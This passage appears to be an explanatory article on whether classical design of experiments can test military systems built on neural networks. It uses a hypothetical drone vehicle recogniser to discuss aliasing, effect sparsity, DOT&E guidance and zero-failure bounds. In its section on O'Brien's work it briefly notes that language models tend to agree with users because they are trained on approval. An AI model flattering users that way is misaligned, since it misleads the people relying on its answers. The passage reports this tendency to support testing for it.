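# Does Classical Test Design Work for Military Systems Built on Neural Networks?

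## What a designed experiment is and what it assumes

Design of experiments is the branch of statistics that plans tests so that a few trials yield information about many conditions. The tester chooses several conditions that might affect the outcome, such as distance or weather, varies them in a pattern planned in advance, and then calculates from the results how much each one changed the outcome. Agricultural researchers developed the first of these methods in the 1920s, and chemists and manufacturers later adopted them.

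Cost gives weapons testers a strong reason to use designed experiments. A single trial of an airborne sensor can require an aircraft, a test range, a crew, target vehicles and suitable weather, so a programme may be able to afford only a few dozen trials. Soldiers will use the sensor at many distances and angles, over many kinds of ground and in most kinds of light. Even a rough list of those conditions has thousands of combinations, and the tester has to draw conclusions about all of them.

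Engineers do developmental testing while building a system, to find faults and check it against its specification. Operational testing comes later, when military users try the system under realistic conditions before the government commits to full production. In the United States, a Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees the operational tests of major systems and reports the results to the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

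A growing number of the systems that reach these testers contain neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets by working through many examples. A perception network takes in sensor data, such as a video frame, and interprets it, for example by drawing a box around part of the picture and giving it the label "tank" and a score between 0 and 1. A control network takes in measurements such as speed, heading and position, and produces actions such as steering commands. Nobody writes down the rules that lead from input to output, so testers have no equations to predict what will happen at dusk or behind a hedge, and must depend on trials. Designed experiments rely on assumptions that reduce the amount of testing needed, and defence bodies dispute whether these hold for networks, partly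 because networks can be brittle (a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output).

### Factors, runs and responses

*Process Improvement*, the chapter on experiments in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's statistics handbook, treats the thing under test as a black box. The tester deliberately changes some inputs and measures some outputs, and needs no theory of what happens in between. The inputs are called *factors*, and the values the tester gives them are called *levels*. For example, light might be a factor, with noon and dusk as its levels. One trial at one combination of levels is a *run*. The *response* is what the tester measures in a run, or averages over several runs.

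A training example in DOT&E's *Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013) helps to explain the remaining terms. It concerns an air-to-ground missile. The response is the miss distance, and the factors are the range to the target, the aircraft's altitude, its speed and the missile variant (new or old). With two levels for each of the four factors there are 16 combinations, and the example has one run at each. Averaging the 16 results by range and speed alone gives the following miss distances, in the units of the original table:

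| | Lower speed (0.85) | Higher speed (0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Short range | 11.3 | 9.1 |
| Long range | 9.9 | 40.8 |

The *main effect* of a factor is the average change in the response when the tester changes that factor from one level to the other. The average miss is 25.4 at long range and 10.2 at short range, so the main effect of range is about 15. The main effect of speed, calculated the same way, is about 14. Neither average is a good description of the missile's behavior, because going from short to long range makes almost no difference at the lower speed but adds nearly 32 to the miss at the higher one. This is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. By convention its size is half the difference between the two range effects, here about 17, which puts it on the same scale as the main effects. An interaction's *order* is the number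 of factors involved, so this one is a two-factor interaction. A three-factor interaction would be present if the range-by-speed interaction differed between, say, low and high altitude.

Testers usually write all this as an equation. If x₁ stands for range and x₂ for speed, each coded as −1 at its low level and +1 at its high level, then

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂ + error

where y is the response, b₀ is the overall average and each of the other coefficients is half of the corresponding effect. For the missile the equation comes out at 17.8 + 7.6x₁ + 7.2x₂ + 8.3x₁x₂, and setting both x's to +1 returns the 40.8 in the corner of the table (give or take rounding). With more factors the equation grows more terms of the same kind. NIST remarks that experimenters often leave out the three-factor term for simplicity, and that the empirical models in common use generally stop at the second order.

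### A drone that has to find armoured vehicles

Suppose an army wants to test a reconnaissance drone's recogniser, a perception network meant to find armoured vehicles in the drone's video. Operators and engineers agree on seven factors that any such test would have to consider, and the tester starts by giving each one two levels.

| Letter | Factor | Low level (−) | High level (+) |
|---|---|---|---|
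| A | Slant range (straight-line distance to the vehicle) | 1 km | 3 km |
| B | Depression angle (how steeply the camera looks down) | 15° | 45° |
| C | Aspect angle (which face of the vehicle the camera sees) | front | side |
| D | Light | noon | dusk |
| E | Background | bare ground | scrub |
| F | Obscuration | in the open | partly hidden |
| G | Vehicle type | tank | personnel carrier |

A run is one pass of the drone over one parked vehicle. The response is the detection rate, meaning the share of video frames in the pass in which the recogniser marks the vehicle correctly. Recording only whether the recogniser found the vehicle on each pass would also work, but it would give much less information. For this reason, DOT&E's training material urges testers to replace yes-or-no measures with continuous ones, such as the distance at which a submarine detects a mine instead of whether it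 detects it. Frames from the same pass resemble one another, so a thousand frames give far less information than a thousand independent trials. Two passes at the same combination of levels will still give different rates, because the exact angle, the texture of the ground and the dust on the lens differ. Such differences, which the tester does not set, are called *nuisance variation*.

Seven factors with two levels each give 2⁷ = 128 combinations. Three levels would give 2,187, and five would give 78,125. A test that covers every combination is called a full factorial, and even the two-level version is too large for a programme that can pay for only a few dozen flights.

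The first saving comes from using every flight to estimate the effect of every factor. In a balanced set of 16 flights, each factor is at its high level in eight and at its low level in the other eight. The main effect of light is the average of the eight high-light flights minus the average of the eight low-light flights, and the same 16 flights give the main effects of the other six factors in the same way. Changing one factor at a time from a fixed baseline would take 64 flights for the same precision, eight at the baseline and eight for each of the seven changes, and would give no information about interactions.

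How precise are 16 runs? If nuisance variation makes the rate differ from flight to flight with a standard deviation of s, an effect estimated from N runs has a standard error of 2s/√N. With s at 10 percentage points and N at 16, the standard error is 5 points. A 20-point effect of dusk would stand out clearly, and a 5-point effect would vanish among the chance differences. Testers express this as *power*, the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it is real, and weigh it against *confidence*, the probability of not announcing an effect where none exists. In one of DOT&E's worked cases, a 32-run test of a ship's computer network, the power for a two-level factor is 0.54 when the effect is half as large as the run-to-run noise, 0.93 when it equals the noise and 0.999 when it is twice the noise. (The figures correspond to a confidence level of about 80%.)

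The larger saving comes from estimating fewer effects. A full factorial in seven factors yields 128 numbers: the overall average, 7 main effects, 21 two-factor interactions, 35 three-factor interactions, and 64 higher-order interactions. If only the average, the main effects and the two-factor interactions matter, 29 numbers describe the system and the other 99 are close to zero. A tester who accepts that assumption can run a *fractional* factorial, a carefully chosen subset of the 128 runs.

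| Runs | What the tester can estimate |
|---|---|
| 128 | Every effect of every order |
| 64 | All main effects and all 21 two-factor interactions, each on its own |
| 32 | All main effects, and 15 of the 21 two-factor interactions on their own; the other six in pairs |
| 16 | All main effects clear of two-factor interactions; the 21 interactions only in groups of three |
| 8 | Main effects only, each mixed with three two-factor interactions |

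All the rows below the first depend on higher-order interactions being small. If they are, adding factors need not add runs. DOT&E's *Flawed Application of Design of Experiments (DOE) to Operational Test and Evaluation* (2013), a memorandum to the Navy's operational testers, objected to a Navy manual that warned against extra conditions because they could make a test grow exponentially. The manual's warning is correct for full factorials but not for fractional ones. The drone test could include an eighth factor, such as the season, in the same 16 runs without confounding main effects with two-factor interactions.

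### How one column comes to hold four effects

*Aliasing* is the mixing of two or more effects in a reduced design, so that no analysis of the data can separate them. The eight-run design for the drone has the most severe form of aliasing. To build it, the tester writes out all eight combinations of the first three factors, A, B and C, then multiplies their signs to get the other four: D = A×B, E = A×C, F = B×C and G = A×B×C. The table below adds a column for the interaction of background and obscuration, E×F, which is the product of the signs in those two columns.

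| Run | A | B | C | D (light) | E | F | G | E×F | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | **+** | + | + | − | **+** | 50% |
| 2 | + | − | − | **−** | − | + | + | **−** | 90% |
| 3 | − | + | − | **−** | + | − | + | **−** | 90% |
| 4 | + | + | − | **+** | − | − | − | **+** | 90% |
| 5 | − | − | + | **+** | − | − | + | **+** | 90% |
| 6 | + | − | + | **−** | + | − | − | **−** | 90% |
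| 7 | − | + | + | **−** | − | + | − | **−** | 90% |
| 8 | + | + | + | **+** | + | + | + | **+** | 50% |

The columns for light, E×F, A×B and C×G are identical.

The detection rates in the last column come from an invented recogniser. It finds 90% of vehicles, except when they are partly hidden in scrub (E and F both high), where the rate falls to 50%. Light has no effect on it. The tester, who does not know this, averages the four dusk runs (1, 4, 5 and 8) and gets 70%, averages the four noon runs and gets 90%, and concludes that dusk lowers the detection rate by 20 points. Background and obscuration also show effects of 20 points each. A report based on these eight flights would wrongly warn commanders against flying at dusk, and would not tell them that the rate falls only when scrub and partial concealment occur together.

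With 16 runs the mistake goes away. The tester writes out all combinations of A, B, C and D, and sets E = A×B×C, F = A×B×D and G = A×C×D. Light now shares its column only with interactions of three or more factors, and its estimated effect for the same recogniser is zero. The E×F interaction (background and obscuration) shares a column with C×D (aspect and light) and A×G (range and vehicle type). That column shows a 20-point drop, and the tester cannot tell from the results alone which of the three interactions is responsible. Background and obscuration both have large main effects, though, so E×F is the interaction to suspect first, and a few extra flights would show which one it is.

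Aliasing can also result from carelessness, without saving anything. DOT&E gave the Navy the example of the Advanced Precision Kill Weapon System, a guided rocket. In its test, all the low-altitude shots were at short slant range and all the high-altitude shots were at long slant range. Performance differed between the two groups, but no analyst could tell whether altitude or range was the cause.

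### Five assumptions

The saving from 128 runs to 16 depends on five assumptions about the system and the test.

The response has to be smooth, meaning that it changes gradually, so that the tester can infer values between the tested points. If the drone flies at 1 km and at 3 km, the fitted equation estimates the result at 2 km by drawing a straight line between them. NIST's *Is there a simple model?* warns that the fitted curves, which are polynomials, are likely to miss a sharp falloff in the response. It recommends a separate experiment on each piece of a surface known to be smooth only in pieces, and says the method does not work for a jagged surface. A tester can add a run at the midpoint, here 2 km, and a result far from the straight line is evidence of curvature. If several factors are at their midpoints at once, however, the result does not identify which of them is responsible.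 The midpoint run would also miss a sudden dip at 2.4 km.

Assuming a smooth, simple response also gives the tester more precise estimates within the tested conditions, because the equation pools data from all the runs. An example in DOT&E's training material calculates uncertainty intervals for the response in four conditions, first from the runs in each condition alone and then from a model fitted to all the runs. The intervals from the model are 25 to 50% narrower. If the model is wrong, however, these narrower intervals are centered on the wrong values.

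*Effect sparsity* is the assumption that only a few of the possible effects are large. Box and Meyer (1985) named it in *Some New Ideas in the Analysis of Screening Designs*, calling the few large effects "active" and treating the rest as inert. They distinguished two ways of using it. An experimenter can decide in advance which few interactions are plausible and design the test to isolate those. Box and Meyer found this awkward, because someone who needs an experiment to learn which main effects matter can hardly be expected to guess which interactions do. The alternative is to assume that only a few factors matter, without specifying which. A 16-run design can test up to eight factors so that, for any three of them, every combination of their settings appears twice. If at most three of the drone's seven factors influence the recogniser, the tester therefore has a complete, repeated experiment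 in those three, whichever they are.

Sparsity also helps testers tell real effects from noise. A small fraction with no repeated runs gives no direct measure of nuisance variation to compare an effect with. Testers therefore usually plot all the estimated effects together, treat the many small ones as noise, and take the few that stand out as real. This works only if many of the effects are small.

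*Effect hierarchy* is the assumption that main effects tend to be larger than two-factor interactions, which in turn tend to be larger than higher-order interactions. Testers therefore credit an aliased column to the lowest-order effect in it. Following this rule produced the false alarm about dusk in the eight-run drone test. The assumption fails in the missile example too, because the interaction of range and speed, at about 17, was larger than either main effect. The tester could see that interaction because the experiment was a full factorial, so no other effect shared its column.

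The tester also has to know which factors matter. DOT&E's *Guidance on the use of Design of Experiments (DOE)* (2010) assigns the choice of factors and levels to subject matter experts, both operators and engineers, at the start of planning. Statistical methods are little help if the experts leave a factor out. Suppose that fresh mud on the vehicles affects the recogniser and nobody thought of it. If every vehicle on the range is clean, the test contains no information about mud. If some are muddy at random, the extra scatter makes every other effect harder to detect. If the muddy ones happen to be the ones at dusk, mud and light are aliased without anyone knowing. Testers guard against this last case by putting the runs in random order. DOT&E has also pressed them to control important factors rather than only record them. Its example was a draft test plan for the ship LHA-6, which listed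 the arrival angle of the incoming threat as something to record. The angle could matter because the ship's guns are not arranged symmetrically, and testers could have controlled it because the targets were under remote control.

Finally, the system has to stay the same during the test. NIST recommends beginning and ending an experiment with identical control runs to reveal any drift in the process, and adding a time term to the equation if there is drift. With crewed equipment, drift usually comes from the crew learning. DOT&E's course warns that if all the short-range shots come first, the crew's growing skill will make long range look better than it is. In the drone test, nobody may retrain the network between the first flight and the last. If the contractor installs new weights after run 8, the earlier and later runs test two different recognisers.

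NIST also lists conditions on the measuring instruments and on the errors, which should scatter evenly around zero at every factor setting. Detection rates near 100% break the condition on errors because they have little room to vary upwards, but analysts have standard remedies, such as transforming the response before fitting.

### Evidence that a few effects usually dominate

A tester can check, or at least argue about, the assumptions of smoothness, known factors and stability for a particular system. Sparsity and hierarchy are claims about how systems in general tend to behave, and the case for them is based on past experiments.

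Box and Meyer analysed a welding experiment, with nine factors in 16 runs, that the National Railway Corporation of Japan had run. The designers had supposed that only four of the 36 possible two-factor interactions might matter. The welds' tensile strength averaged 43.0 kg per square millimetre. Two factors, the drying period and the material, had effects of 2.15 and 3.10, and none of the other 13 estimates reached 0.5. The experiment therefore reduced to four repetitions of a two-factor test, and the repetitions unexpectedly showed that strength was far more scattered with one material than with the other. A detection rate could behave in the same way, with a good average at dusk but wide variation from pass to pass, and a tester who looked only at averages would miss the variation.

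The weld experiment is only one example. Box and Meyer judged from a set of published fractional experiments that the share of active effects might range from 0.15 to 0.45, and used 0.30 as a working average. Their fuller account, *An Analysis for Unreplicated Fractional Factorials* (*Technometrics*, 1986), used 0.20. These figures describe the effects that a small design can estimate, in which main effects and low-order interactions are heavily represented.

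Li, Sudarsanam and Frey (2006), in *Regularities in Data from Factorial Experiments*, applied the same statistical criterion to 113 data sets from published factorial experiments to decide which effects were active. About 41% of the main effects were active, about 11% of the two-factor interactions and about 7% of the three-factor interactions. The sizes of the effects followed the same order, as effect hierarchy predicts. They also found support for heredity, meaning that a two-factor interaction is much more likely to be active when both of its factors have active main effects. The drone's tester used this reasoning to pick out background and obscuration from three candidates.

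These percentages support fractional designs less strongly than they first appear to, because interactions are numerous even though each is unlikely to be active. With seven factors, the expected active effects are about three main effects (41% of 7), two two-factor interactions (11% of 21) and two three-factor interactions (7% of 35). In the eight-run design, each main effect shares its column with three two-factor interactions. If each of those has an independent 11% chance of being active, the chance that at least one contaminates the main effect's estimate is 1 − 0.89³, or about 30%. The 16-run design avoids this particular problem, which is a good reason to fly the extra eight runs.

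Meyer and Box (1992), in *Finding The Active Factors in Fractionated Screening Experiments*, showed that the conventional analysis of highly fractionated designs can miss interactions, and even important factors that act mainly through interactions. They proposed calculating the probability that each factor is active while allowing for interactions.

The experiments behind these percentages studied physical products and processes, such as welding, moulding, machining, materials and chemical processing. The people who ran them knew their process, chose factors they expected to matter and often varied them over a modest range around settings that already worked. The physics relating a weld's strength to drying time, for example, usually produces gradual curves. Neither collection includes a trained network, so neither is direct evidence of how many of the drone's 127 effects would be large.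 The collections do show that sparsity was a reasonable expectation for the kind of equipment military testers had when they adopted the method.

### Why the Pentagon's test office adopted the method

According to the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that advises DOT&E, no standard methodology for testing military systems existed until recently. This began to change when DOT&E and the services' operational test agencies jointly endorsed designed experiments in *Using Design of Experiments for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2009), while cautioning that the approach "will not necessarily reduce the scope of resources for adequate testing". That November DOT&E's new director, J. Michael Gilmore, gave his reasons in *Test and Evaluation (T&E) Initiatives* (2009). He wrote that early tests lacked realism and so missed failures that came to light at the end of a programme,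 when repairs were expensive or impossible. He wanted a common method that would link developmental and operational tests into one sequence, with the early ones screening out unimportant factors. He also wanted test results to include a stated level of confidence and a measure of how much of the system's range of use the test had covered. The 2010 guidance turned these aims into a list of what he looked for before approving a test plan. By 2013 all the operational test agencies had adopted the practice to some degree, but Gilmore complained that the Navy's testers still designed most tests around a single pass mark. He asked them to name the statistical model behind each test, and his own example used a model with main effects and second-order interactions.

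## Deciding whether the test is about average performance or worst cases

Gilmore wanted every test result to include a stated level of confidence, but that confidence can be about different things. The drone's tester may want to know how often the recogniser finds vehicles across the conditions soldiers will meet, and how distance, light and the other factors change that rate. These are questions about *average performance*, the mean result over a stated set of conditions. Or the tester may want to know in which of those conditions, if any, the recogniser fails badly. That is a question about *worst-case performance*, the poorest result anywhere in the set. The tester has to choose between these questions, or divide the budget between them, before planning any flights, because flights that estimate an average well can easily miss a rare failure.

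Suppose recogniser A detects a vehicle about 88% of the time in every condition. Recogniser B detects it 90% of the time in 98% of passes but always misses it in the other 2%, because of some unusual mix of angle and background. B's average is 88.2%, almost the same as A's. If rates vary from flight to flight with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average of 16 flights has a standard error of 2.5 points, so 16 flights cannot separate the two recognisers by their averages. The choice between them would hardly matter to a commander who wants to know how many vehicles the drone will find over a month, but it would matter a great deal to one who sends a convoy down a road because the drone found nothing there, especially if the enemy has learned what makes B fail.

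Defence bodies disagree about how far designed experiments can be trusted for testing neural networks, partly because their writers are addressing different questions.

### The case against relying on designed experiments

*Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), an early sceptical paper from IDA, covers machines that perceive their surroundings, reason about them and choose actions without a person directing each step. The *state space* of such a machine is the set of all situations it could be in, including its current sensor inputs, memory contents, mission and available actions. Sparrow and colleagues argued that this space is too large to test exhaustively, and too complex and nonlinear for designed experiments to guarantee adequate coverage.

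They did not think random sampling would solve the problem either. A random sample represents real use only if the tester draws each kind of condition about as often as it will occur in the field. They wrote that nobody is likely to know those frequencies for autonomous systems, even without an enemy trying to create unfavourable conditions.

If neither planned nor random conditions are adequate, testers cannot establish dependability by observing missions from the outside and counting successes. Sparrow and colleagues concluded that testers need instruments that record how the machine perceives, reasons and selects actions. They pointed to two recent crashes in which a Tesla in a semi-autonomous mode hit a stationary fire engine at 60 mph, and another in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian at night. The outcomes did not show whether each car had failed to perceive the obstacle,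 misjudged it or chosen the wrong response. They also wanted efficient ways to search the state space for trouble spots.

The argument has limits, as its proponents acknowledge. An anti-lock braking system decides by comparing a sensor reading with a threshold, and ordinary testing works for it because few variables are involved. The objection applies more strongly to systems with many variables, such as a recogniser that takes in a whole video frame.

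A year later, in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, a conference briefing on test and evaluation (T&E), Tate (2019) observed that military testers have usually tried to establish what a system can do. With safety-critical systems, the main job is to confirm what the system won't do, and he thought autonomous systems had more in common with these. He was also more specific about designed experiments, saying that testers "can't rely solely" on them because they do not know what all the factors are and cannot assume smooth behaviour between the tested points. The drone's 16-run test assumes that all the factors are known and that behaviour between the tested points is smooth.

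The word "solely" matters because Tate did not want to discard the method. One of his slides lists designed experiments among the old tools that "aren't useless". He also matched nine testing tools to ten challenges that autonomy creates. He marked designed experiments as applicable to six of the challenges, including linking a system's performance to its autonomous functions, but not to elevated safety concerns or changes after fielding.

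This view later appeared in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025), which tells testers that they will typically have to characterise average and worst-case performance separately, perhaps with different methods. For the average, it "might be possible" to use designed experiments. For worst cases, in the Department's view, testers need sequential red-teaming, in which they act as an adversary and use each result to choose the next attempt, to find failures that lie between the points of an ordinary test plan.

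The Department's reason is that designed experiments tend to overestimate how predictable a machine-learning system is. Testers calculate the margin of error for every prediction, including predictions for untested conditions, from the scatter of the results around the fitted equation. A sudden drop in performance at 2.4 km would not affect the drone's results at 1 km and 3 km, so the margin at 2.4 km would be as narrow as if there were no drop. The Department had the same doubts about covering arrays, which are sets of runs that include every combination of levels of any two (or more) factors at least once.

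Brittleness also makes failures hard to reproduce. A crew can fly the same combination of factor levels twice, but it cannot reproduce the same image pixel for pixel, so a failure on the first flight may not recur on the second. A clean second flight is therefore not evidence that anyone has fixed the fault.

On an undated web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the same Department of Defense office attributed the difficulty to machine learning's lack of an underlying theory. Without one, testers cannot describe a system's performance envelope, meaning the limits within which it behaves predictably, so they cannot interpolate between points in a large state space. The office concluded that traditional test design "may be insufficient".

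### The case for designed experiments

DOT&E had for years promoted designed experiments as a way to get the coverage that Sparrow and colleagues said they could not provide. A 2016 briefing by its staff, *Value of Statistical Thinking in DOD T and E*, describes the method as a structured approach to planning that ensures "adequate coverage of the operational envelope". The briefing was about operational testing in general, not neural networks.

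In *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) made a similar claim about systems that include AI. Their example is a satellite network that monitors shipping, and they handle the size of the state space by using a different kind of test at each stage of development.

The tester first examines the software that assigns tasks to the satellites in isolation, using simulations, which are cheap to run. The tester uses a covering array to choose unusual ships that vary in country of origin, type, size and location, and adds them to historical traffic data. The tester then adds runs wherever the results are uncertain or change sharply. Next, the tester examines a satellite with real hardware and simulated inputs. These runs are expensive, so the tester uses a designed experiment with few factors, such as the weather,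 whether an adversary is active, and whether the software did badly, moderately or well in earlier simulations of that type of scenario. Once the satellites are in orbit, each team of ground controllers works through several scenarios, so that differences between teams can be separated from differences between scenarios.

This makes sense on a limited budget because it saves the expensive runs for questions that simulation can't answer. But gaps in the simulation carry over to the designed experiment. If the simulated runs never produced the scenario in which the software fails, the tester will put that scenario in the "did well" group and treat it as an easy one. Lanus and colleagues described a hypothetical case and left to later research the question of whether results from small components predict the whole mission's success.

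Karen O'Brien, a former evaluator for the US Army, thinks that people who test AI often make too little use of classical methods. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) discusses large language models (LLMs), neural networks that generate text. Her example is a system that answers soldiers' questions from a fixed collection of documents. She sorts the factors that might affect its answers into five groups and suggests levels for each: the user, the task, the documents, the system itself and the kind of answer required. For instance, a tester can ask the system the same question with and without a typing error to isolate the error's effect.

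Some of O'Brien's factors are suspected weaknesses. Language models tend to agree with the user because developers train them partly on people's approval. O'Brien therefore recommends including enough questions whose correct answer is "no", or which contain a false statement the system has to contradict. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that designed experiments only measure averages, because a tester who suspects a particular failure can make it a factor and measure how large it is. The method helps much less with failures that nobody suspects, and O'Brien accepts that even a simple system has more factors than anyone could test, so evaluators have to set priorities.

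The strongest official support came in September 2025, when the office that had published the February guidebook issued a companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). It lists "scientific test and analysis techniques", a group of statistical methods that includes designed experiments, as one of three methods that apply to every autonomous system, and notes that regulations already require them for military systems. According to the Department, these techniques let testers break a complicated environment into parts and identify the most critical factors and interactions. They also include sequential testing, in which testers build on earlier results. The guidebook refers testers who need help to a centre of expertise on these techniques at the Air Force Institute of Technology.

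The Department listed "accurate characterization of performance and risk" as a primary outcome of these techniques. The only costs and limitations it listed were the time and money that planning takes and the need for statistical expertise. It did not include the February warning that predictions between tested points may be too confident. Yet earlier in the same volume, the Department said that black-box components may have no physical model that can predict their outputs, and that the conditions an autonomous system might encounter could easily number in the billions or trillions.

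### Where the two sides contradict each other

DOT&E and Sparrow and colleagues define "coverage" differently. For DOT&E, a test covers the operational envelope if the tester has chosen factors and levels that span it and has balanced the runs across them. For Sparrow and colleagues, coverage extends to every state the machine could be in, including states that depend on its memory and on factors nobody has listed. The drone's 16 flights include every combination of levels for any three of the seven factors, but no distances between 1 km and 3 km and no mud. Whether this coverage is adequate depends on what the tester wants to conclude.

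Trillions of possible combinations of conditions don't prevent a tester from estimating average performance from a random sample, provided that the tester can say what mix of conditions the average should represent. The precision of the estimate depends on how many runs the tester makes and how much the results vary, and hardly at all on how many conditions the tester could have chosen. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 voters is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one.

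Not knowing how often each condition will occur is a more serious problem, and designed experiments handle it better than random samples. A random sample gives the average for only one mix of conditions, but a designed experiment estimates the effect of each factor separately, so commanders can recalculate the average for the missions they expect. If the detection rate is 90% at noon and 70% at dusk, a unit that flies half its missions at dusk can expect 80%, and one that flies three-quarters of them at dusk can expect 75%. These averages are only as accurate as the equation fitted to the test data.

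The two sides do contradict each other about the margins of error around that equation. In February the Department wrote that designed experiments make machine-learning systems look more predictable than they are. In September it credited a group of techniques that includes designed experiments with characterising performance and risk accurately. Both statements could be true, but only of different networks. Which one is true of a particular network depends on whether its response changes gradually and whether a few effects dominate, and testers can investigate both.

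The September guidance divides the work in much the same way as the February guidance, but doesn't give the reason. The Department listed 15 challenges in testing autonomous systems and matched them to methods. It said the statistical techniques help with eight of them, the most important being test coverage. The eight don't include black-box components or exploitable vulnerabilities, for which the Department pointed testers to adversarial testing, among other methods. Neither guidebook advises testers to give up designed experiments, and in September the Department wrote that no single method can produce enough evidence.

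### How many runs it takes to see a rare failure

Testers who are worried about rare failures can calculate how likely a test is to find one, but they first have to define a failure carefully. In the February guidebook, the Department of Defense described a hypothetical chemical-weapons detector whose developers had an incentive to detect every attack. Training would then push the detector towards false alarms, possibly until it was unusable. Similarly, a tester who counts only missed vehicles might approve a recogniser that labels every bush as a tank. In the calculation below, a pass counts as a failure if the recogniser marks the vehicle correctly in fewer than half of the frames or marks something else as a vehicle.

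Suppose that 2% of the conditions in which soldiers will use the drone produce a failure, and that the tester draws the conditions for each run at random. Each run then has a 98% chance of avoiding the failures. If the runs are independent, the chance that all of them avoid the failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the share of conditions that fail and n is the number of runs. For 16 runs this is 0.98¹⁶, or about 0.72. Nearly three out of four such tests would end without a single failure. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester needs enough runs to bring 0.98ⁿ down to 0.05, which takes 149.

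The same formula also works in reverse. If a test ends with no failures, the tester can ask how large p could be without making that result surprising. The usual convention is to find the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time, which is

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 runs with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.9%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 such tests would have no failures. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

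| Random runs | Chance of missing every failure if 2% of conditions fail | 95% upper bound on the share of failures if none occur |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85% | 31% |
| 16 | 72% | 17% |
| 32 | 52% | 8.9% |
| 60 | 30% | 4.9% |
| 149 | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 1.0% |

A few dozen flights can therefore rule out frequent failures but not occasional ones, and a single failure in 60 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 4.9% to about 7.7%. Testing alone is impractical for very rare failures. Sparrow and colleagues noted that the military fields equipment containing explosives only after analysts have put the chance of a catastrophic failure below a limit, typically one in a million or one in ten million. A tester would need about three million runs without a failure to demonstrate a rate below one in a million. Engineers instead combine tests with analysis of the design, and Sparrow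 and colleagues proposed building a similar argument for autonomous systems.

The zero-failure bound is attractive mainly because it assumes so little about the network. It holds however jagged the network's response is and however many factors interact. It holds even if testers overlook a factor, such as mud, as long as that factor varies in the test as it will in the field.

But the bound depends on how the tester draws the runs. O'Brien stresses that pass-or-fail trials have to be independent and interchangeable, and warns that uncontrolled trials can produce misleading confidence intervals. With a language model, text from an earlier question may still be in the model's working memory and influence the next answer. With the drone, each pass counts as one trial because its frames are not independent. Sixteen clean passes give an upper bound of 17%. If those passes contained 1,000 frames,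 a tester who treated each frame as an independent trial would report 0.3%.

The mix of test conditions also has to resemble the mix in real use, and Sparrow and colleagues doubted that anyone could ensure this. Suppose the recogniser fails in 40% of passes over partly hidden vehicles in scrub and never fails elsewhere. If such scenes make up 5% of the tester's random draws, the overall failure rate is 2%. An enemy that notices the weakness and partly hides half of its vehicles in scrub raises the rate to 20%, even though the tester's calculation was correct for the test's mix.

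### Why a planned set of conditions gives no such guarantee

A tester who flies the drone's 16-run fractional design without a failure can't use any of these figures. The formula assumes that conditions are drawn at random, so every failing condition could turn up in any run. In a planned design the tester chooses the conditions, and a condition outside the plan can't turn up. Testers do randomise the order of the runs, but that doesn't change which conditions are tested.

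In the 16-run design, the tester set the background by multiplying the signs for range, depression angle and aspect (E = A×B×C). As a result, whenever the drone sees the side of the vehicle from 3 km away at a 45° depression angle, the vehicle is in scrub. No flight shows the camera that view on bare ground. If the recogniser fails only in that situation, it fails in 8 of the 128 combinations, or about 6%, and the 16 flights miss every one. Repeating the whole plan ten times would miss them too. The tester would have 160 flights without a failure, and the formula would give an upper bound of 1.9% on the failure rate, less than a third of the true share.

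The test also misses failures that occur only between the levels. If the recogniser fails only between 2.3 km and 2.5 km, a tenth of the distance from 1 km to 3 km, flights at 1 km and 3 km will never find the problem, however many are flown. Sixteen flights at random distances between 1 km and 3 km would miss it about 19% of the time.

On the other hand, the planned design is better than random sampling at finding failures that depend on up to three factors, because it tests every combination of those factors' levels. For example, the recogniser might fail whenever it is dusk, the background is scrub and the vehicle is partly hidden. The 16-run plan always includes two flights in those conditions, whereas sixteen random draws from the 128 possible combinations would include none about 12% of the time.

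The tester may want some of both. With 60 flights, for example, 16 could follow the plan and 44 could use conditions drawn at random. The tester would use the planned flights to estimate the effects of the seven factors. If none of the random flights failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 6.6%.

### What the tester can claim afterwards

Each kind of test supports a different kind of statement about the recogniser.

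| Kind of test | A claim it can support | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Designed experiment | "Detection is 20 percentage points lower at dusk than at noon, give or take 10." | A smooth response, few large effects, and a complete list of important factors |
| Random runs | "We are 95% confident that fewer than 5% of missions like these will fail." | Independent runs, and a mix of conditions that matches real use |
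| Red-teaming | "The recogniser fails in these particular conditions." | Conditions that could really occur |

Red-teaming gives the strongest evidence that a failure exists, since one example is enough, but it doesn't give a failure rate. If testers find 10 failures in 40 attempts, that doesn't mean the recogniser fails 25% of the time, because they chose the attempts to make it fail. If they find none, a cleverer or more persistent adversary still might.

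Testers then have to decide how much a failure matters. In its February guidebook, the Department of Defense pointed out that a network's worst errors sometimes occur in conditions that are rare in real operations, where the risk is tolerable, and sometimes at moments critical to the mission. Red-teaming can uncover a failure, but deciding whether to accept it requires an estimate of how often soldiers will encounter it, which is a reason to use random or planned runs as well.

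None of the three supports the claim that the recogniser never fails. The Department mentions that formal methods, which are mathematical techniques, can sometimes compute limits on a trained network's worst errors. Where they can't, designers may add runtime assurance, a monitor that hands control to a simpler backup when the network can't be trusted.

### When the network changes

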